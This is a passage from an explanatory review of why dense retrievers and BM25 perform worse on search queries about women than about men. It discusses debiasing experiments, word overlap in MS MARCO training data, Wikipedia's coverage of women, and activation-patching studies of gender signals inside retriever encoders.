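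The researchers had expected a different result because of an earlier study. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to predict people's occupations from their biographies. They altered the training data in three ways meant to reduce gender bias: duplicating examples to balance the genders within each occupation (oversampling), discarding examples to do the same (subsampling), and deleting names and gendered words (scrubbing). They then used the same compression score as the later retrieval study to measure how easily a probe could recover gender from each model's vectors.

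To measure bias, they took the difference between how often the model correctly classified women and men in each occupation, and correlated it with the percentage of women in that occupation. A value near 1 means that the model does best on women in occupations with many women and on men in occupations with many men. They measured this twice, the second time after retraining only the final classification layer on the original data:

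| Change to the training data | Gender compression | Bias | Bias after retraining the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampling | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampling | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbing | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling more than halved the bias but left most of the gender information in the vectors, and the bias returned when the final layer was retrained on the original data. Orgad and colleagues call this superficial debiasing. Across their models, compression explained at most 35% of the variation in any bias measure before the retraining and up to 57% afterwards. In a second task, working out which person a pronoun refers to, it explained around 80% of the variation in most measures.

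Retrieval and occupation prediction therefore do differ, but less sharply than if gender information in the vectors caused bias in one and not the other. In occupation prediction, scrubbing removed the most gender information but reduced this measure of bias only from 0.76 to 0.70. The removal method doesn't explain the difference, since Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues repeated the earlier study with INLP and got equivalent results.

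A more likely explanation is that gender plays a different part in the two tasks. Recognising a nurse's biography doesn't require the nurse's gender, so a classifier that uses gender is taking a shortcut that fails for male nurses, and removing gender prevents this. In a query like "Who plays the sister in Home Alone 3?", gender is part of the question. Removing it takes away information needed to answer both female and male queries, so it is not surprising that retrieval gets worse for both.

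### What the INLP test could have missed

Even with equal losses, the gender signal could have been responsible for two or three points of the gap without the experiment detecting it. If each query's change in score has a standard deviation of 0.27, the estimate used earlier for two systems on the same queries, the change in the gap has to reach about four to five points to be distinguishable from chance. The exact threshold depends on how many of the 816 queries are female and how many are male, and averaging over 24 retrievers lowers it somewhat.

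Equal losses in points can also widen the gap relative to the scores. If female queries scored 15 and male queries 20 before the deletion, and both lost five points, the gap would stay at five points but grow from 25% to 33% of the male score.

INLP removes only linear information about gender, but this limitation is less serious here because the retriever scores documents with a dot product. For any one query, that score is a linear function of the document's vector, so if no linear classifier can tell women's pages from men's, the scores can't reliably separate them either. A nonlinear trace of gender would matter more in a system that passes the vectors through further layers. The main exception is when gender can still be read from the vectors of pages within a single profession.

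The most important objection is that a retriever could encode pages about women less well without using a gender signal at all. The earlier toy example, with gender as the first entry of each vector and "prime minister" as the second, can be adapted to show this. Suppose the encoder captured less of the woman's career than of the man's, so that her passage is $(1,1)$ and his is $(-1,2)$. A general passage about Finnish politics is $(0,1.7)$. The female query is $(1,2)$ and the male query is $(-1,2)$:

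| Query | Right passage, before | General passage, before | Right passage, after | General passage, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 3 | 3.4 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Male | 5 | 3.4 | 4 | 3.4 |

Deleting the gender entry lowers the correct passage's score by one for both queries. The female query still fails and the male query still succeeds, so the gap doesn't change, even though it comes entirely from the vectors.

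An encoder trained on far fewer texts about women than about men may be worse at summarising the texts about women, just as dense retrievers are worse with rare entities. Half of Contriever's training text came from Wikipedia, and 85% of the labels were male in the set of Wikipedia texts about people that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used for probing.

A dense retriever also has no separate classification layer that could be biased. Everything it has learned is in its encoder, since the dot product has no learned parameters. The experiment is good evidence that the readable gender signal is not the main cause of the gap, but it doesn't rule out other properties of the vectors. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one architecture, in English, with a linear method. Contriever was also trained without relevance judgements, so their result doesn't show whether these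 judgements create a gap in retrievers trained on them.

### Word overlap in the relevance judgements

Seyedsalehi and colleagues looked for the cause of the MS MARCO gap in that training data. A retriever that starts from a pretrained language model should learn more easily that a passage answers a query if the two already look related, for instance because they share words. If male queries share more words with their judged passages than female queries do, training will favour male queries.

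To test this, they used their classifier to find 14,000 female and 14,000 male queries in the MS MARCO training set and calculated the BM25 score between each query and its judged passage. The male queries scored higher overall, with more female queries at the low end and more male queries at the high end.

They then balanced the two sets of scores in two ways. Query matching works as follows:

1. Sort the female and male queries into bins by their BM25 scores.
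2. Draw a male query at random, and draw a female query from the same bin.
3. Repeat until no more pairs are left, and discard the remaining queries.

The two groups then have the same spread of scores, but some of the labelled data goes unused. Query generation avoids this by adding queries. The DocT5 model writes five queries for each passage in the collection, about 44 million in all, and the classifier labels them by gender. When a bin has fewer queries of one gender, generated queries of that gender with scores in the bin's range make up the difference.

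Seyedsalehi and colleagues retrained their retrievers on each balanced set. Both methods narrowed the gap by a statistically significant amount, and generation narrowed it more. The effect was clearest in a retriever based on DistilRoBERTa (a compact version of RoBERTa), which ended up with similar scores for female and male queries. Average performance over all queries stayed about the same and sometimes rose with generated queries. The text gives no figures for the remaining gaps.

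This is the only experiment so far in which changing a suspected cause clearly shrank the gap between female and male queries. It supports the view that training data contributes to the gap, but it doesn't establish that word overlap is the reason. Matching also changes the number of training queries, and generation adds variety. Retraining with the same number of queries removed or added at random would have separated these effects from the effect of balancing.

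The gap could have narrowed partly because results for male queries got worse, even with a steady overall average. Male queries make up about 4% of the MS MARCO queries the classifier labelled for testing, so if their MRR fell by 0.05, the average over all queries would fall by only 0.002.

Male queries may also get higher BM25 scores partly because they contain more names. BM25 gives extra weight to rare words, and names are rare. Suppose, with invented counts, that "selleck" occurs in 300 of the 8.84 million passages and "pregnant" in 30,000. Under a common version of the IDF term, $\ln(N/n)$, where $N$ is the number of passages and $n$ the number containing the word, a match on "selleck" has a weight of 10.3 and a match on "pregnant" a weight of 5.7. All five of the male queries that Seyedsalehi and colleagues print as examples name a man, while two of the five female ones are about pregnancy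 and mammograms.

### What BM25's gap implies

BM25 also had a gap on the same queries, only slightly smaller than those of the two dense retrievers. BM25 uses no vectors and is not trained on relevance judgements, so a biased encoder or biased training cannot explain its gap. Something about the queries, the passages or the choice of judged passages must make female queries harder for a method that only counts words.

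The dense retrievers' gaps don't necessarily have the same source. A dense retriever could cope well with low word overlap and still have a gap of similar size because it encodes women's pages badly. BM25's gap also isn't independent support for the overlap explanation, because Seyedsalehi and colleagues measured overlap with BM25. Finding that BM25 gives the judged passages higher scores for male queries is nearly the same as finding that it ranks them higher, although a passage's rank also depends on the scores of competing passages.

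A regression could help to separate overlap from the rest of the gap:

$$s(q)=\alpha+\beta\,o(q)+\delta\,\mathbb{1}[q\in F]+\varepsilon_q$$

Here $s(q)$ is the query's reciprocal rank, $o(q)$ is its word overlap with the judged passage, and the indicator is 1 for female queries. The coefficient $\delta$ is the gap that remains between female and male queries with equal overlap. Overlap should be a plain share of matching words, to avoid weighting names.

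Tang and colleagues ran a similar regression on political questions from Reddit, and their results suggest that the answer may differ between retrievers. They found that all five dense retrievers tended to return articles that matched the asker's political lean. When they adjusted for how left- or right-leaning each question's vocabulary was, the tendency persisted in three retrievers but was no longer distinguishable from zero in the other two. The comparison with gender is only an analogy, because Tang and colleagues measured which group's words a question contained, not its overlap with a relevant document.

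### Judgements as a yardstick

Missing relevance judgements can also distort the gap when researchers score a ranking. Balancing the training data does not correct this error, because the scores still depend on the same passages marked as relevant.

Annotators' stereotypes could influence what they mark. In their book on gender bias in search, Seyedsalehi and colleagues describe an experiment by Krieg and colleagues in which crowd workers rated the relevance of documents that were identical apart from their gendered words. Raters tended to rate relevant documents slightly higher when the gender matched the stereotype, such as a woman in a text about housework, but the differences were small and mostly not significant. Female and male raters gave similar ratings, but that part of the experiment had only ten raters of each gender, so it could have detected only a large difference.

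The content of the judged passages differs more clearly. The book reports that passages for female queries contained more words for anxiety and sadness, while those for male queries contained more for anger, achievement, power, work and leisure. Some of this difference may reflect stereotypes on web pages. But even fairly written passages about mammograms would produce some of the same pattern, so the difference is also evidence that the two groups of queries concern different topics.

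### How Wikipedia covers women

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia's articles about women may be poorer or less informative, and cite *Men Are Elected, Women Are Married* (Sun and Peng, 2021) as having found this. But Sun and Peng measured which events the articles describe, not how good or informative the articles are. They collected the "Career" and "Personal Life" sections of celebrities' articles across eight occupations, used a program to detect events in them, and compared how often each event occurred for women and for men. The events most typical of women's career sections included "divorce" and "marriage" for writers, "wedding" for actors and "birth" for comedians. For example, the elopement of the actors Loretta Young and Grant Withers appeared under "Career" in her article and under "Personal Life" in his.

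That is evidence of biased writing, but it doesn't show that the articles are shorter or less informative. The bias could still affect retrieval. If a paragraph about an actress's films also covers her wedding, the encoder has to fit both into one vector and may lose some detail about the films. Sun and Peng did not test this, and neither did any of the studies of ranking quality.

English Wikipedia also has fewer biographies of women than of men. Smith reports in *Celebrating a Milestone* that women were the subjects of 408,183 of its 2,040,570 biographies in December 2024, or 20.0%, up from 15.5% about ten years earlier. By June 2026 the share was 20.38% of 2,135,812, according to WikiProject Women in Red, a group of Wikipedia volunteers who write missing biographies of women. These counts imply that about 28% of the biographies added in between were about women, but the overall share is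 rising slowly because there were already so many biographies.

Women have historically had fewer chances to become notable, so a share of 20% does not by itself measure editors' bias. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of gaps in Wikidata, cites a study in which the ratio of women to men on Wikipedia is low for people born before the nineteenth century, then rises steadily, and is on course to reach parity for people born in 2034. It is fairer to compare women and men of similar standing. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), an overview of research on Wikipedia, reports that women are systematically less likely to have an article than similarly notable white men.

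Recent studies of professors found the opposite. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026), an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper, reviews two of them. In the first, Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar examined 5,825 biology professors at leading American research universities. Women were less likely than men to have a Wikipedia biography until 2018, but by 2024 they were 25% more likely, and their biographies tended to be longer. Editors affiliated with Women in Red had created 78 of the 163 women's biographies added since 2015. In the second, a survey of 1,839 professors in Germany, the odds of having a biography were about 40% higher for women after adjustment for other factors, and the difference was concentrated in science and engineering.

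Both studies cover a profession that volunteers have deliberately targeted, whereas the women in Natural Questions are mostly entertainers. Natural Questions, which dates from 2019, also uses a fixed copy of Wikipedia that predates the reversal among biologists. Poor coverage may therefore have contributed to the gap on NQ-gender even if Wikipedia has since improved. None of this evidence applies directly to MS MARCO, whose passages come from the wider web.

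### Why missing articles may not lower the score

The version of Natural Questions that retrieval researchers use includes only questions with an answer on Wikipedia. A question about a woman with no Wikipedia article would therefore have dropped out before anyone tested a retriever. Her missing article would leave searchers worse off, but it can't lower the female average or affect the measured gap.

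Missing articles can affect the gap only indirectly, for example by giving the encoder less text about women to learn from. Adding articles about women could even widen the gap. Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar found that the women with biographies had fewer publications and citations than the men. If new articles tend to be about less famous women, a new benchmark would include more questions about them. Dense retrievers do worse on obscure people, so the female average could fall even though searchers could find answers that weren't there before.

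Short, vague or badly organised articles are a better candidate for the cause of the gap than missing ones, because questions about their subjects can stay in the benchmark. Researchers could test this by running the same queries over a current copy of Wikipedia, with new relevance judgements for both groups. If the gap shrinks more overall than it does for women whose articles have barely changed, the collection was part of the cause.

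### Whether the queries are harder

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also suggest that queries about women could be "structurally harder in some way", but they don't say how. Female queries may have a gender constraint more often than male queries do. If so, deleting gender should hurt female queries more.

The equal losses are only weak evidence against this. Suppose the deletion lowers scores by eight points on queries with a constraint and doesn't affect the others. If 70% of female queries and 40% of male ones have a constraint, the average losses would be 5.6 and 3.2 points. That difference of 2.4 points is too small for NQ-gender to detect reliably. And if the comparison used only queries with a constraint, as one description of the results implies, it can't test the idea.

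A more direct test would be to replace the description in each failed query with the person's name. For example, "who was the first female prime minister of Finland" would become "when was Anneli Jäätteenmäki prime minister of Finland". If the retriever then finds the passage it missed, the page is in the collection and its vector is good enough to match her name and office, so the retriever had failed to link the description to her. If it still misses the passage, the problem is more likely to be the page or its vector. Running the test on failed queries about both women and men would show whether the two groups fail for different reasons.

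### Gender signals inside the retriever

Chen and colleagues studied a different gender effect, whether male, female or neutral wording in a document affects the score that dense retrievers give it. They tested five retrievers on queries where gender should make no difference, and many documents scored about the same in all three versions. When scores differed, gendered versions tended to score below neutral ones, and female versions below male ones.

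To find where the difference arises, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the encoder on two versions of a document, then ran it again on the lower-scoring version while copying in one internal value from the higher-scoring one. If the score moves towards that of the higher version, the copied value carries some of the gender signal. The size of the effect is

$$\text{PE}=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{low}}}{\sqrt{1+(s_{\text{high}}-s_{\text{low}})^2}}$$

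where the denominator stops pairs with tiny differences from dominating the average.

The signal was already in the input embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words before the network processes them. It then reached the final document vector mainly through a few attention heads, the components that move information between words. In the DistilBERT models, two heads in the last layer had the strongest effects, and three heads in the layer before had weaker effects. In the MiniLM model, the effect was spread over more heads.

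Replacing these heads' outputs with their averages reduced the score differences, which confirms that the heads help cause them. The main exceptions were documents whose neutral word also appeared in the query, such as "partner" in "when is a partner too tall?" The heads evidently also help match a document's words to the query's, so disabling them could damage retrieval in general.

Chen and colleagues then tried to control the preference by steering. They calculated $v$, the average difference between the internal values for two versions of a document, and added a multiple of it while the model ran:

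$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

Intervening at the input embeddings shrank the differences between male and female versions whether $\alpha$ was positive or negative. This may be a neutralising effect, but since both signs had the same result, the intervention may just be adding noise. At the attention heads, $\alpha=5$ favoured the female versions and $\alpha=-5$ favoured the male ones. The researchers did not measure how either intervention affects ranking quality.

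These findings are compatible with the gap between female and male queries coming from something other than a preference for male wording. Such a preference hurts a female query only when a wrong passage about a man scores almost as high as the right one, and it doesn't affect the order of two passages about women. The preference can therefore be real and easy to measure, as Chen and colleagues found, but change few rankings.

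Deleting the gender signal should remove most of such a preference, so if the preference were the main cause of the gap on NQ-gender, the deletion should have shrunk the gap. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no sign that it did. The comparison is imperfect because the two studies used different retrievers. The ones Chen and colleagues tested were trained on pairs of queries and answers, which might have given them a stronger preference.

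### Where to make the repair

*The Birth of Bias* (2022), a study of how gender bias develops in a language model, argues that repairing a model's internal representations works only if those representations cause the behaviour. On that principle, deleting gender from the vectors is a poor repair, because it made results for gendered queries worse without narrowing the gap. Steering the attention heads may be useful against a preference for male wording in results where gender is irrelevant, if it doesn't disrupt word matching, but there is no evidence that it would help people find women.

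If the encoder represents women's pages badly, it needs better training on those pages. Extra examples about obscure people are promising because they already help with rare entities. Women should benefit more than men if more of the women are obscure. This approach also doesn't require labeling anyone's gender.

Problems with relevance judgements call for two different repairs. Training the retriever on balanced data changes the results searchers see. Adding missing judgements to the test set corrects the measured gap but leaves those results unchanged. The new judgements should come first, because without them it is hard to know how large a gap the training has to close.

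Wikipedia's editors are best placed to improve poor articles, and Women in Red's record with biologists suggests that a targeted campaign can work within a decade. Developers can help sooner by updating the collection or adding other sources. Adjusting the retriever to favour women's pages would be a bad substitute, because ranking an article higher doesn't add the information it lacks.

If the female queries are harder, the search system could turn a description into a name before searching, or retrieve a list of office-holders and then look for the woman on it. Either method would improve results for anyone who describes a person, male or female, without knowing the name. It would narrow the gap only if more of the female queries are of this kind.
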